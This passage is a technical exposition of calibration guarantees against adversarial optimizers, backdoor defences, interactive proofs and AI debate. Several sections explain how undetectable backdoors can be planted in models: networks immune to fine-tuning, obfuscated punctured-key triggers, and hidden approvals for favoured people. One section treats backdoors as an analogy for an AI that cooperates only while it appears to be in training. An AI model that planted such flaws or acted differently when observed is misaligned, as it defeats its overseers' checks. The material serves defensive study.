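The usual measure of how far a predictor is from perfect calibration is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gap between each predicted value and the outcome rate among cases that received it. Gopalan and Hu's 2025 survey shows that this measure is equivalent to allowing every possible test of the prediction, however erratic. As a result, a tiny change in the predictions can greatly change the error. Suppose half the cases always have outcome 0, half always have outcome 1, and a predictor gives 0.5 to all of them. Its expected calibration error is 0. If it instead gives 0.499 to the cases with outcome 0 and 0.501 to those with outcome 1, the error rises to 0.499.

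One solution is to remove tests from the class. *Smooth calibration error* allows only tests whose output changes gradually with the prediction, so a change in the third decimal place has little effect. In the example, the smooth error is about 0.0005. Gopalan and Hu report that this measure can also be estimated efficiently from samples.

Removing tests also lets a forecaster reach a low average error in fewer forecasts when it predicts one outcome at a time and sees each result before predicting the next. A method from 1998 achieves a total expected calibration error of about T^(2/3) after T forecasts. Later work proved that no method can reach √T for this measure, and the best possible rate is still unknown. For some newer measures, several papers from 2024 and 2025 give methods that reach about √T. Ignoring constants, the average error falls to 0.01 after a million forecasts at the older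 rate and after 10,000 at the newer one.

Gopalan and Hu add that no known calibration measure has every property they want. Smooth calibration error, for instance, doesn't extend well to outcomes with more than two possible values.

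## Does that guarantee cover inputs an optimizer has selected?

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability limit a predictor's errors on random draws from a population, but an optimizer doesn't choose its inputs at random. The guarantee still limits the predictor's errors on those inputs if the optimizer picks them from the same population using a rule in the test class.

Let S be the set of cases that the optimizer selects, and let μ be the fraction of the population in S. Suppose the predictor passes the test for S with tolerance α, so that

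| E[ (y − p(x)) × 1_S(x) ] | ≤ α,

where 1_S(x) is 1 for selected cases and 0 for all others. The left side is an average over everyone, so it equals μ times the average error on the selected cases. Dividing by μ gives

| E[ y − p(x) | x ∈ S ] | ≤ α/μ.

With α = 0.01, the average error is at most 0.1 if the optimizer selects a tenth of the population and at most 0.5 if it selects a fiftieth. If it selects a hundredth, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because predictions and outcomes all lie between 0 and 1. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, use the same scaling in their definition of calibration and note that estimates inevitably get worse as the set gets smaller.

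No better bound follows from the test alone, because a predictor can be exact on everyone outside S and have all its permitted error on S. If it predicts 0.9 for a group whose true rate is 0.4, and that group is a fiftieth of the population, its error averaged over everyone is only 0.01. The approximate posterior that dropped an unlikely hypothesis failed in the same way, because all its error fell on a few rare inputs.

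An optimizer that draws N inputs from the population and submits one of them can make any input at most N times as likely as it was in the population. If the class contains a test for the optimizer's selection rule, the error is at most αN. With T past cases and |G| groups, the method of Gupta and colleagues reaches an α of about √(ln|G| / T). Ignoring constants, holding the error to 0.1 with 1,000 groups takes about 7 million past cases when the optimizer picks from 100 inputs, and about 70 billion when it picks from 10,000.

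### Selecting by the score itself

The simplest optimizer picks whatever the predictor scores highest. A multicalibrated predictor handles this rule well because its tests can depend on the prediction. About 90% of the cases that receive 0.9 have outcome 1, regardless of how the optimizer chose them over cases that receive 0.5. In the example where S = V + E, halving every score was a correction of this kind.

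Multiaccuracy isn't enough to cover inputs an optimizer has selected, because its tests don't depend on the prediction. An optimizer could select the half of group A that a multiaccurate predictor rated 0.4, even though only 20% of that half had outcome 1.

Many optimizers search by changing an input slightly, checking the score and keeping the change if the score rises. Whether such a search ends at a given input depends on the predictor's answers on other inputs, so testing whether the search ends there requires oracle access to the predictor, and predictors that pass such tests can be enormous. The search may also reach inputs that never occur in the population. For these inputs μ is 0, so the guarantee sets no limit at any tolerance above zero.

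### A feature that no test computes

In the two-group example, the predictor gives 0.2 to everyone in A and 0.6 to everyone in B. Suppose that A consists of two equal halves, that the outcome is 1 for 0% of cases in one half and 40% in the other, and that no test in the class computes the feature that separates them. The predictor passes every test. An optimizer that can compute the feature submits only cases from the 0% half, where every prediction is 0.2 too high. That half is a quarter of the population, so a test for it in the class, with a tolerance of 0.01, would have limited the error to 0.04.

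The error can be much larger when the predictor is confident. If 99% of a group has outcome 1 and the predictor predicts 0.99 for every member, an optimizer that can identify the remaining 1% can get inputs with outcome 0 accepted with a prediction of 0.99.

The builder can repair the predictor by adding the missing feature to the class, if the feature is known and easy to compute. This repair is impossible when a pseudorandom function generates the outcomes, because an efficient evaluator can do no better than predict ½ for every case. An optimizer that holds the key can submit only cases with outcome 0, so the evaluator's prediction is off by ½ each time.

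However, outcomes can reveal selection even when nobody understands the selection rule. If the evaluator predicts 0.2 for each of 20 cases from one supplier and all 20 outcomes are 0, its own predictions gave that result a chance of about 1%. The evaluator can easily check whether a case came from this supplier, and it can add that test to the class without finding the feature the supplier selected on.

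### Populations that shift

Statisticians face a similar problem when they have data on one population and want an average for another. They often use *propensity score reweighting*, which weights each case by w(x), its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the source. Suppose the target is 80% A and 20% B, and the source is half A and half B. The weights are then 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the weighted average outcome is 0.28. But estimating the weights requires data from the target.

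*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed that a multicalibrated predictor, trained only on the source, can replace the weights. *HappyMap* (2023) summarises the result: the predictor's estimate for any target is about as accurate as the best reweighting in a given class of weight functions, and multiaccuracy is enough for this. In the example, a predictor that gives 0.2 to A and 0.6 to B averages 0.28 over the target, although nobody knew the target during training.

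The average error on the target equals E[w(x)(y − p(x))] on the source. If w, scaled down to lie between 0 and 1, is in the class of functions, the predictor's tolerance limits this error. Selection by an optimizer is the special case where w is 1/μ on S and 0 elsewhere.

When w is not in the class, the error depends on how far w is from the nearest function in the class, according to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026). For the optimizer that submits the worse half of A, w is 4 on that half and 0 on everyone else. With tests only for A and B, the nearest available weights are 2 on all of A and 0 on B. The difference is +2 on the worse half of A, where the predictor is 0.2 too high, and −2 on the better half, where it is 0.2 too low. Each half is a quarter of the population and contributes ¼ × 2 × 0.2 = 0.1, so together they account for the whole error of 0.2.

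*Multicalibration Boosting* also cites experiments in which multicalibrated predictors matched reweighting and often beat it. An optimizer can choose a w far from everything in the class, so success on ordinary populations is weak evidence about inputs an optimizer has selected.

### Decisions that change outcomes

All of this assumes *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes but the outcome rate for each kind of case stays the same. People who respond to the evaluator's rule can break this assumption. Suppose group B contains the borrowers who have repaid two earlier loans, and 60% of them repay the next one. Members of A learn this and take out two tiny loans to qualify, but still repay a larger loan only 20% of the time. The evaluator predicts 0.6 for them, which is 0.4 too high. If as many newcomers enter B as there were members before, the group's repayment rate falls to 40%.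 Testing on the old data couldn't have revealed this, because the old members did repay 60% of the time.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the guarantee to shifts of this type by using tests that depend on the outcome as well as the case. The class must then include every ratio between the target and source joint probabilities of a case and its outcome. In the loan example, the builder would have had to anticipate how repayment would change once people knew the rule.

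A published prediction can also change the outcome directly. A forecast of a traffic jam may keep enough drivers at home to clear the road. In the extreme case, the outcome is 1 exactly when the announced probability is below ½. Any announced probability is then wrong by at least ½, so a predictor that always gives the same answer to the same case cannot be calibrated.

### When an adversary picks every case

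Forecasters can deal with this by randomising. In *online multicalibration*, there is no fixed population at all, and an adversary supplies the cases one at a time. In the version that Gupta and colleagues study, each round has three steps:

1. The adversary, who knows everything that happened in earlier rounds, chooses a probability distribution over cases and outcomes.
2. The forecaster sees the case but not the outcome, chooses a probability distribution over forecasts, and draws one.
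3. The forecaster learns the outcome.

After T rounds, the forecasts should be calibrated on every group in the class. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary see the forecaster's distribution before choosing the outcome's distribution, but not the number the forecaster draws.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that calibration is possible in such a game. In a simple method that achieves this, the forecaster chooses from a fine grid of forecasts between 0 and 1. For each forecast v, it keeps a tally of the sum of y − v over the rounds in which it forecast v. A positive tally means that v has been too low. The tally at 0 can never be negative and the tally at 1 can never be positive, so there are always two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one's tally is at least zero and the upper one's is at most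 zero. The forecaster picks randomly between these two.

Suppose the tallies are +3 at 0.4999 and −3 at 0.5001, and the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If the outcome is 1, either +3 becomes about +3.5 or −3 becomes about −2.5. The sum of the squared tallies then rises by 3.25 or falls by 2.75, an average rise of 0.25. The average rise is the same if the outcome is 0. If the adversary knew the result of the coin toss before choosing the outcome, it could raise the sum by 3.25 every time.

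For any pair on a fine enough grid, with suitable odds, the average rise is at most about 1 per round. After 10,000 rounds, each tally's average size is therefore at most about 100, or 1% of the number of rounds.

Gupta and colleagues extend this to many groups. Their penalty grows exponentially with each tally, so their tolerance depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. With 1,000 groups and 10,000 rounds, the tolerance is about 0.026, ignoring constants. The work per round is proportional to the number of groups that contain the current case.

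Their proof relies on the minimax theorem from game theory. If the forecaster knew the adversary's distribution for a round, it could forecast the average outcome, and the penalty would barely grow. The theorem implies that a forecaster that can randomise does equally well without knowing the distribution.

The guarantee holds however much computing power the adversary has, as long as the adversary can't predict the forecaster's random numbers. Even an adversary that can factor any number or invert any one-way function has to choose an outcome before it learns the forecast, so *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration* (2025) places no assumptions on the adversary. But if the random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a computationally unbounded adversary could work out the seed from earlier draws and predict the next one.

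### The price in rounds

The forecaster's total error over all its forecasts grows as T^(2/3). *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method does better in general, even with three groups that don't overlap.

The rate comes from a trade-off between rounding error and chance. A forecaster that knows each outcome's true probability and rounds it to one of m values makes rounding errors that total up to about T/m over T rounds. It uses each value about T/m times, so chance leaves a gap of about √(T/m) between the expected and actual counts at each value, or √(mT) in total. With a million rounds and m = 100, both totals are 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

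In the proof, the outcomes are independent coin tosses whose probabilities the forecaster can determine from the case. The three groups contain the rounds where the forecast is well above the true probability, well below it, or close to it. Forecasts far from the true probability accumulate a large error in one of the first two groups, and forecasts close to it accumulate unavoidable noise in the third. The adversary fixes its strategy in advance and computes almost nothing, so the T^(2/3) rate is an information-theoretic limit that more computing power would not remove.

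The rate gets much worse with more than two possible outcomes. For n outcomes, Huang and colleagues give a rate of T^(n/(n+1)), up to logarithmic factors. With ten outcomes, the average error per round shrinks as T^(−1/11), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10¹¹ times as many rounds. Their algorithm does better if the outcome probabilities vary in only a few directions, which need not be specified in advance, but an adversary can choose probabilities that vary in all directions.

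### What the adversary can still do

The online guarantee limits only the average error, so the error in a single round can be large. With a tolerance of 0.01 over 10,000 rounds, the errors in a group can add up to 100. An adversary could supply thousands of good cases and then about 100 worthless ones that the forecaster rates close to 1. That does little harm if every case has the same stakes, but a great deal if a worthless case late in the sequence is 1,000 times as harmful as an early one.

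Groups outside the class are also still unprotected, although learning from outcomes helps. If the adversary sends only the worse half of A, every outcome is 0 and the forecasts for A fall towards 0. But if the adversary mixes the two halves equally, the forecasts settle near 0.2, which is right on average for A but wrong by 0.2 for every member. An adversary that gains only from the worse half can therefore include the better half to stop the forecasts for A from falling to 0.

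The forecaster also has to learn each outcome. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but a buyer may never find out whether a model contains a backdoor.

### Logical induction

Computation can eventually settle a claim about what a program will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies how a forecaster should assign probabilities to such claims, and to other mathematical sentences, before anyone has proved or refuted them.

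Each day the forecaster sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence, and that price is its probability for the sentence. The share pays $1 if the sentence is true. A *trader* is a program that places an order on each day n after computing for a time polynomial in n. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all the assignments of truth values that the proofs published so far allow, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

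For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share every day never risks more than $5 and has gained $500 after 1,000 days, so this market is not a logical inductor.

The traders serve as the test class. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, gives the intuition that if prices keep failing to reflect a pattern an efficient program can identify, some trader can profit from it. Where there is no such pattern, prices follow frequencies. If no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents. This resembles a multicalibrated predictor that assigns probability ½ to outcomes it can't distinguish from coin tosses, but the test class here is every polynomial-time trader rather than a finite list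 of groups.

The market also has a counterpart to a forecast that changes its own outcome, in sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at any other price would win every time. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out by requiring each order to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the market can choose that price. Continuity serves the same purpose as random forecasts in online calibration, because it prevents a trader from reacting sharply to a tiny difference in price.

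To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues list all efficient traders. On day n, their algorithm simulates the first n traders, caps what each can lose, and combines their orders, with smaller weights for traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combination could too, but the chosen prices prevent that. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the running time unspecified because it depends on the order of the list.

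Any algorithm with this guarantee has to spend more computation than each trader it resists. If a market's prices took only polynomial time to compute, a trader could compute them before placing its order. It could then bet on "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", buying if the sentence is true and selling if it is false, and gain at least 50 cents each time. The continuity rule wouldn't stop it, because its order wouldn't depend on the observed price. It could also keep its possible losses bounded by waiting for each bet to pay out before making the next.

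An optimizer with enough computing power to run the inductor's own algorithm can exploit it with the same bet. Online multicalibration can resist an unbounded adversary because it guarantees accuracy only on groups the forecaster itself checks. In both settings, the forecaster has enough computing power to run every test it is guaranteed to pass. Garrabrant and colleagues note that restricting the traders further, for example to about n² steps, would allow faster inductors that miss more patterns.

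The criterion also permits large finite losses. A trader may gain a million dollars from a logical inductor, as long as its gains eventually stop growing. No one can calculate in general how long the prices take to become accurate. If a computable function gave, for each provable sentence, a day by which its price had risen close to $1, it could be used to decide which sentences are provable, and no method can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

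## Can an evaluator be protected without recognising the bad input?

The guarantees for test classes don't cover inputs that the evaluator's own tests can't single out. But an evaluator may be able to protect itself from a bad input without recognising it. A co-author of the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Or Zamir, compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The equivalent for a model with a planted flaw is a procedure the evaluator applies every time, without checking whether anything is wrong.

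An evaluator can train the received model a little further on trusted data and hope that this disrupts any flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can prevent this by converting any neural network into one that is a layer deeper, gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the new training aims at. The converted network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight leaves every output the same. Gradient descent moves each weight according to how much a small change in it would help, so it moves none of them.

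### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

The same paper has a more successful procedure, which leaves the model alone and changes how the evaluator uses it. Suppose the model h gives scores between −1 and 1. The evaluator makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, and averages the model's scores. Two inputs that are close together compared with σ produce almost the same cloud of noisy copies, so their average scores h̃ must be close too:

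| h̃(x) − h̃(x′) | ≤ (3.84/σ) × ‖x − x′‖.

This holds for every model, including a malicious one. The evaluator can't compute the average exactly, but about 740 runs of the model are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% probability, however many coordinates the input has.

Averaging also blurs the model's correct answers. If the true value changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region of d-dimensional space, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d. The evaluator can measure the accuracy of h̃ directly on held-out examples.

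Choosing σ is difficult. The example key for the random-feature backdoor had length 20 in 10,000 dimensions. To guarantee that adding it moves the score by no more than 0.25, the evaluator needs a σ of about 308. The bound on the extra error is then about 61,500 × L, which stays below 0.1 only if L is below 0.0000016. If every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, no two inputs are more than 200 apart, so the true value could vary by only about 0.0003 over all possible inputs. The bound may be loose, but with these numbers it gives no useful guarantee for any task where the true value varies enough to be worth predicting.

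The evaluator therefore needs to know in advance that the alterations are small. A trainer who knows σ can plan for larger ones. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that adding an error-correcting code to their signature backdoor lets it survive noise much smaller than the alteration. They suggest that the evaluator might notice large alterations by other means.

Averaging also assumes that the attacker alters the inputs rather than the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax office that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The seller might build in a secret list of favoured people whose returns the model always approves. To defeat the noise, the seller makes the model approve all inputs close to each favoured person's return, so that every noisy copy is approved too. These nearby regions can contain so few real returns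 that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

### Rebuilding an answer from answers elsewhere

The 2024 paper avoids this problem by querying the model at points that have little to do with the input. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random u, ask for x + u and y − u, and then ask for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right for about 61% of the choices of u, so a majority vote over 201 choices is right more than 99.9% of the time, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

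Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for a model whose correct answers follow a linear function, a constant plus a weighted sum of n coordinates. The inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The model is nearly right on most of them, but the attacker can make it give any answer on a fraction ε. The attacker can also choose the input x* that the evaluator has to judge.

The evaluator draws two points x and x′ on a straight line through x*, in such a way that each point on its own is evenly distributed over the whole region. Each then lands on a planted error with probability at most ε, wherever the attacker put the errors. A linear function's values at x and x′ determine its value at x*, because its graph along the line is straight. Splitting x* into u and x* − u, as in the addition example, doesn't work here because x* − u may fall outside the region, or in a part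 of it where the attacker has planted errors.

Drawing x′ evenly along the line would be a mistake. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*, only one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius, so an evenly distributed point is almost always near the edge. Both points are therefore far from x* and close in distance to each other. If x lies at 0.98 of the radius and x′ at 0.99, the estimate for x* is

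99 × f(x) − 98 × f(x′),

where f is the supplied model. An error of 0.001 in each answer can grow to 0.197. In general the error grows in proportion to n, and the theorem requires the model's ordinary answers to be within δ/(20n) of the truth to guarantee an error of at most δ at x*.

The evaluator repeats this with fresh pairs and takes the median of the estimates. Suppose 5% of the model's answers are planted errors. Then at most a tenth of the pairs contain one, and in the ball example about another tenth have points too close together to give a good estimate. The median of 50 estimates is off by more than δ only if at least 25 are bad, which happens about twice in a million attempts. These 100 queries are enough in any dimension n. The method needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the linear function from scratch takes on the order of n.

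The attacker still controls where the answer falls within the margin of δ. A second version of the method removes this influence on average, if the noise in the true labels is random and not malicious. It compares the model with some labelled examples, measures any bias the attacker has introduced, and subtracts it. The error then grows by a factor of roughly n^0.9 instead of n.

The method extends to polynomials of degree k, for which the evaluator needs k + 1 points on the line. In n dimensions, the errors grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k. This is about 730 million for cubic polynomials in 100 dimensions, so the supplied model would need about nine more correct decimal places than the final answer.

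The third family consists of functions on strings of +1s and −1s. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the coordinates. For example, the function that gives −1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both −1 equals

½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

A function is *Fourier-heavy* if every parity in its sum has a weight of at least some threshold τ, here ½. If an attacker changes 1% of the answers, no weight can move by more than 0.02, so the four real parities keep weights of at least 0.48 and every other parity stays at 0.02 or below. The *Goldreich–Levin algorithm* finds all the parities with large weights by querying the model. The evaluator then discards the model and estimates the four weights from its own labelled examples. The result has almost exactly the same distribution whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, so even an observer with unlimited computation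 could learn practically nothing from it about the attacker's choices.

This family includes decision trees that ask at most log₂ n yes-or-no questions. No polynomial-time method is known for learning them from random examples, so the supplied model saves the evaluator substantial computation. However, the theorem allows far fewer errors than the small example suggests. For 128-bit strings, the model may be wrong on only about two inputs in a million. To confirm this with 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to check the model on about 1.8 million labelled examples and find no errors.

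All three results allow the attacker to choose the model and the input, but not the population or the true answers. The evaluator can test the model's accuracy, but in general it cannot test whether the true answers belong to one of the three families, and the guarantee does not hold if they don't. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if the true answers had no pattern, knowing the answer at one point would not help predict the answer at another, and a query would be no more useful than a random example. Nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs or loan applications are close to any of these families, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

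### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still notice when somebody uses it, since the auditor then has the triggering input as well as the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
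2. An input x* drawn at random from the population becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class that gives a different answer at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of the population.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half of the time, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description, and the attacker knows the defender's method. The trigger has to be random because the game would otherwise be symmetrical. An attacker who could choose the trigger might start from a function with one odd answer and create the backdoor by removing that answer.

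Without limits on computation, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's probability of failure grows in proportion to the VC dimension times ε, until the defender can do no better than guess.

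Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in 100,000. The defender draws a batch of 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses them to predict the answer at the input it is checking, ignoring the function's own answer there. The chance that a batch contains an altered input is at most one in five. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh batches, takes a majority vote, and reports a trigger if the vote disagrees with the function's answer. With enough batches, it is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time. The defence fails if ε is as large as 1/10, because there might then be only ten inputs, all equally likely, with every pattern of answers possible. If the attacker changes one answer, the defender cannot tell which pattern was the original.

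The general prediction method takes exponential time, but an efficient learner can replace it when the class has one, so efficient learning implies efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove that the converse fails, though only for functions that can look up values in a random table too large to store. No efficient learner can predict such functions, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* that is close enough to f. Even if the class also allows one exception per function, the defence still works because the defender can read the exception in the function's description. They conjecture that the converse also fails for a class of ordinary efficient functions if one-way functions exist.

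Decision trees are a more natural case where defending takes less work than learning. Take trees with at most 1,000 leaves on uniformly random bit strings, and let ε be 2⁻⁶⁰. A leaf at depth 30 receives one input in 2³⁰, so a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability less than one in a million. Suppose x* reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*. The two paths together fix at most a + b bits, and the functions disagree on every input that shares those bits. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total, and the functions can disagree on at most ε of it, so a + b must be at least 60. Since a is almost certainly below 30, b is above 30. The defender only has to run the tree once and report a trigger if the leaf is at depth 30 or more.

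No such shortcut works for every class. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit for a pseudorandom function. After learning x*, it prepares a *punctured* key, which computes the function everywhere except at x* and leaves the value there looking random. It then obfuscates a new circuit that uses this key and stores the wrong answer for x*. A circuit with the same punctured key and the right answer would compute the same function as the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the right answer with the wrong one is also undetectable, because without the full key either bit looks equally likely. An efficient defender given x* and the entire circuit therefore does no better than guessing whether the circuit is wrong at x*.

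Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce this construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in a looser sense. They study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only while it sees signs of being in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because nothing forces the AI system's trigger to be random. An optimizer that searches a finished model for its worst input isn't limited to random inputs either. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues lets the attacker choose the input, but to do so it assumes that the attacker doesn't control the population.

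### Refusing an altered input instead of classifying it

Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that, computation aside, an evaluator that may refuse suspicious inputs has only a slightly easier task than one that must always answer. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels an input x, and gives every input within distance ε of x either the same label or a refusal. Anyone can then build a classifier that never refuses and is correct on everything within ε/2 of x. Given an altered input z, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns its label. If z is within ε/2 of x, the search succeeds because x is one of those points, and any point it finds is within ε of x, so the label is right.

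Repetition codes have the same factor of two. If an input contains five copies of its label, an evaluator that refuses whenever the copies disagree is safe against four changes, while one that takes a majority vote is safe against two.

The search that turns a robust detector at distance ε into a robust classifier at distance ε/2 needs no further training data. So if there is too little data to train the classifier, there is also too little to train the detector. But the search can take an enormous amount of computation, so an evaluator that lacks only computation may gain a lot from being able to refuse inputs.

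In the noisy-parity task, for example, a learner that has recovered the full set of checks from unaltered strings can accept a string as class 0 if it passes all of them, accept it as class 1 if it passes them with every bit flipped, and refuse everything else. With 62 of the 80,000 bits altered, this evaluator never accepts a string as the wrong class, because no string in one class is that close to the other. Tramèr's search turns the evaluator into a classifier that withstands 31 altered bits, enough to defeat every efficient learner under the noisy parity assumption, but there are about 10¹¹⁸ ways to change 31 bits for it to search through.

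### When the optimizer cannot find the bad input

Computational hardness can also protect the evaluator. A classifier may have adversarial examples near most inputs and still be safe if no feasible search can find them. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that such a case can be constructed by adding a digital signature to an existing task.

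One construction starts with any classifier that is usually right but easy to fool. Each input x comes with a signature on x and the public key that verifies it. The new classifier checks the signature, refuses the input if the check fails, and otherwise gives the original classifier's answer. An attacker who changes x would have to forge a signature.

The source of the inputs draws a new pair of keys for every input. With a single permanent pair, the learner would need to receive the public key separately from the examples, and nobody without the private key could generate new examples. But with new keys, an attacker could replace the public key with one of its own. An error-correcting code guards against this. If the encoded key has 8,000 bits and the code corrects changes to an eighth of them, the attacker would have to alter more than 1,000 bits to substitute another key.

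An attacker with unlimited computation can leave the key unchanged and search for a valid signature. If changing 10 bits fools the old classifier and signatures are 512 bits long, changing 522 bits is enough to fool the new one. If attackers may change up to 1,000 bits, the unlimited attacker succeeds as often as it did against the old classifier, while an efficient attacker's success rate is at most negligibly higher than the classifier's ordinary error rate.

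Garg and colleagues also describe a classifier that never refuses. It is almost always right against efficient attackers, but an unlimited attacker can make it wrong about half the time. Conversely, they prove that if efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones on a task whose examples are easy to generate, then it must be possible to generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but one that no efficient algorithm can find. Any defence of this kind therefore depends on an unproved hardness assumption.

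Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply to the refusing classifier. It requires that the detector accept no wrongly labelled point nearby, and here such points exist but are hard to find. The reduction's exhaustive search would find the forged signatures.

In these constructions, the evaluator can have far less computing power than the optimizer, as long as the optimizer can't forge a signature. The protection also requires the optimizer to start from an input signed by an honest source and change only a limited part of it. An optimizer that writes its own input can generate its own key pair and sign that input. A permanent key held by a trusted source would prevent this, but the signature would then show only where the input came from, and the classifier itself would be as easy to fool as before.

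## Can a stronger party help a weaker one to judge its claims?

An evaluator can also question the stronger party instead of inspecting its work alone. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a prover that wants it to accept a claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the mid-1980s. Unlike the reader of an ordinary written proof, the verifier asks questions and chooses them at random.

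The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the usual definition of an interactive proof. If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, no prover succeeds with probability above 1/3, however much computing power it has. Repeating the exchange 101 times and taking a majority vote cuts both error probabilities to less than one in a thousand.

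### Checking a sum without adding it up

Five of the eight settings of a, b and c satisfy the formula "(a or b) and (b or c)". A verifier can't do this count with 100 variables, but the *sum-check protocol* lets a prover convince it of the answer.

The two parties first turn the formula into a polynomial. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and the whole formula becomes

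f(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(b + c − bc).

The count is the sum of f over all eight settings. Both parties do arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101, and can evaluate f at any number, including ones with no logical meaning. The prover claims that the sum is 5.

1. The prover sends the sum over b and c with a left open, g₁(a) = a + 2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 2 + 3 = 5 and picks a random value for a, say 10. The prover must now justify g₁(10) = 12.
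2. The prover sends the sum over c with a = 10 and b left open, g₂(b) = 10 + b − 9b². The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 10 + 2 = 12 and picks b = 2, which gives −24.
3. The prover sends g₃(c) = 8c − 16. The verifier checks that g₃(0) + g₃(1) = −16 − 8 = −24 and picks c = 5, which gives 24.

Finally, the verifier computes f(10, 2, 5) itself. This is (10 + 2 − 20)(2 + 5 − 10) = (−8)(−3) = 24, so it accepts.

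Suppose the prover had claimed 6. Sending a + 2 would fail the first check, so it has to send a different line, such as 2a + 2. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line gives the right value for at most one of the 101 choices of a. For any other choice, the prover starts the second round with another false claim (for a = 10, that the remaining sum is 22) and has to send a false quadratic. Two different quadratics agree on at most two values, so the second lie goes undetected for at most two choices of b, and the third for at most one choice of c. The false claim therefore passes with probability at most 4/101, or about 4%.

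For m variables, degree at most d in each, and a prime p, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most md/p. With 100 variables, degree 10 and a 128-bit prime, this is below 10⁻³⁵. The bound needs no hardness assumption, but the prover must send each polynomial before it learns the random number used to check it. If it knew in advance that a would be 10, it could send a false line that has the correct value at 10.

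The verifier does about 100 short checks and evaluates f once. The prover may have to add up 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Adi Shamir used sum-check to prove that interactive proofs exist for every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes some claims that something doesn't exist. For example, if a formula can express what counts as a wrong output, then "this program has no wrong outputs" is the claim that a certain count is zero.

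In the last step, the verifier needs the formula to evaluate f at a point like (10, 2, 5). If the claim depends on human judgement, for example on whether a clause in a contract is fair, that judgement has no formula, so nobody can evaluate it at 10. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult such a black box.

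### Debate between two strong parties

A second strong party can make up for the missing formula. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers before a human judge, rewarding each only for winning.

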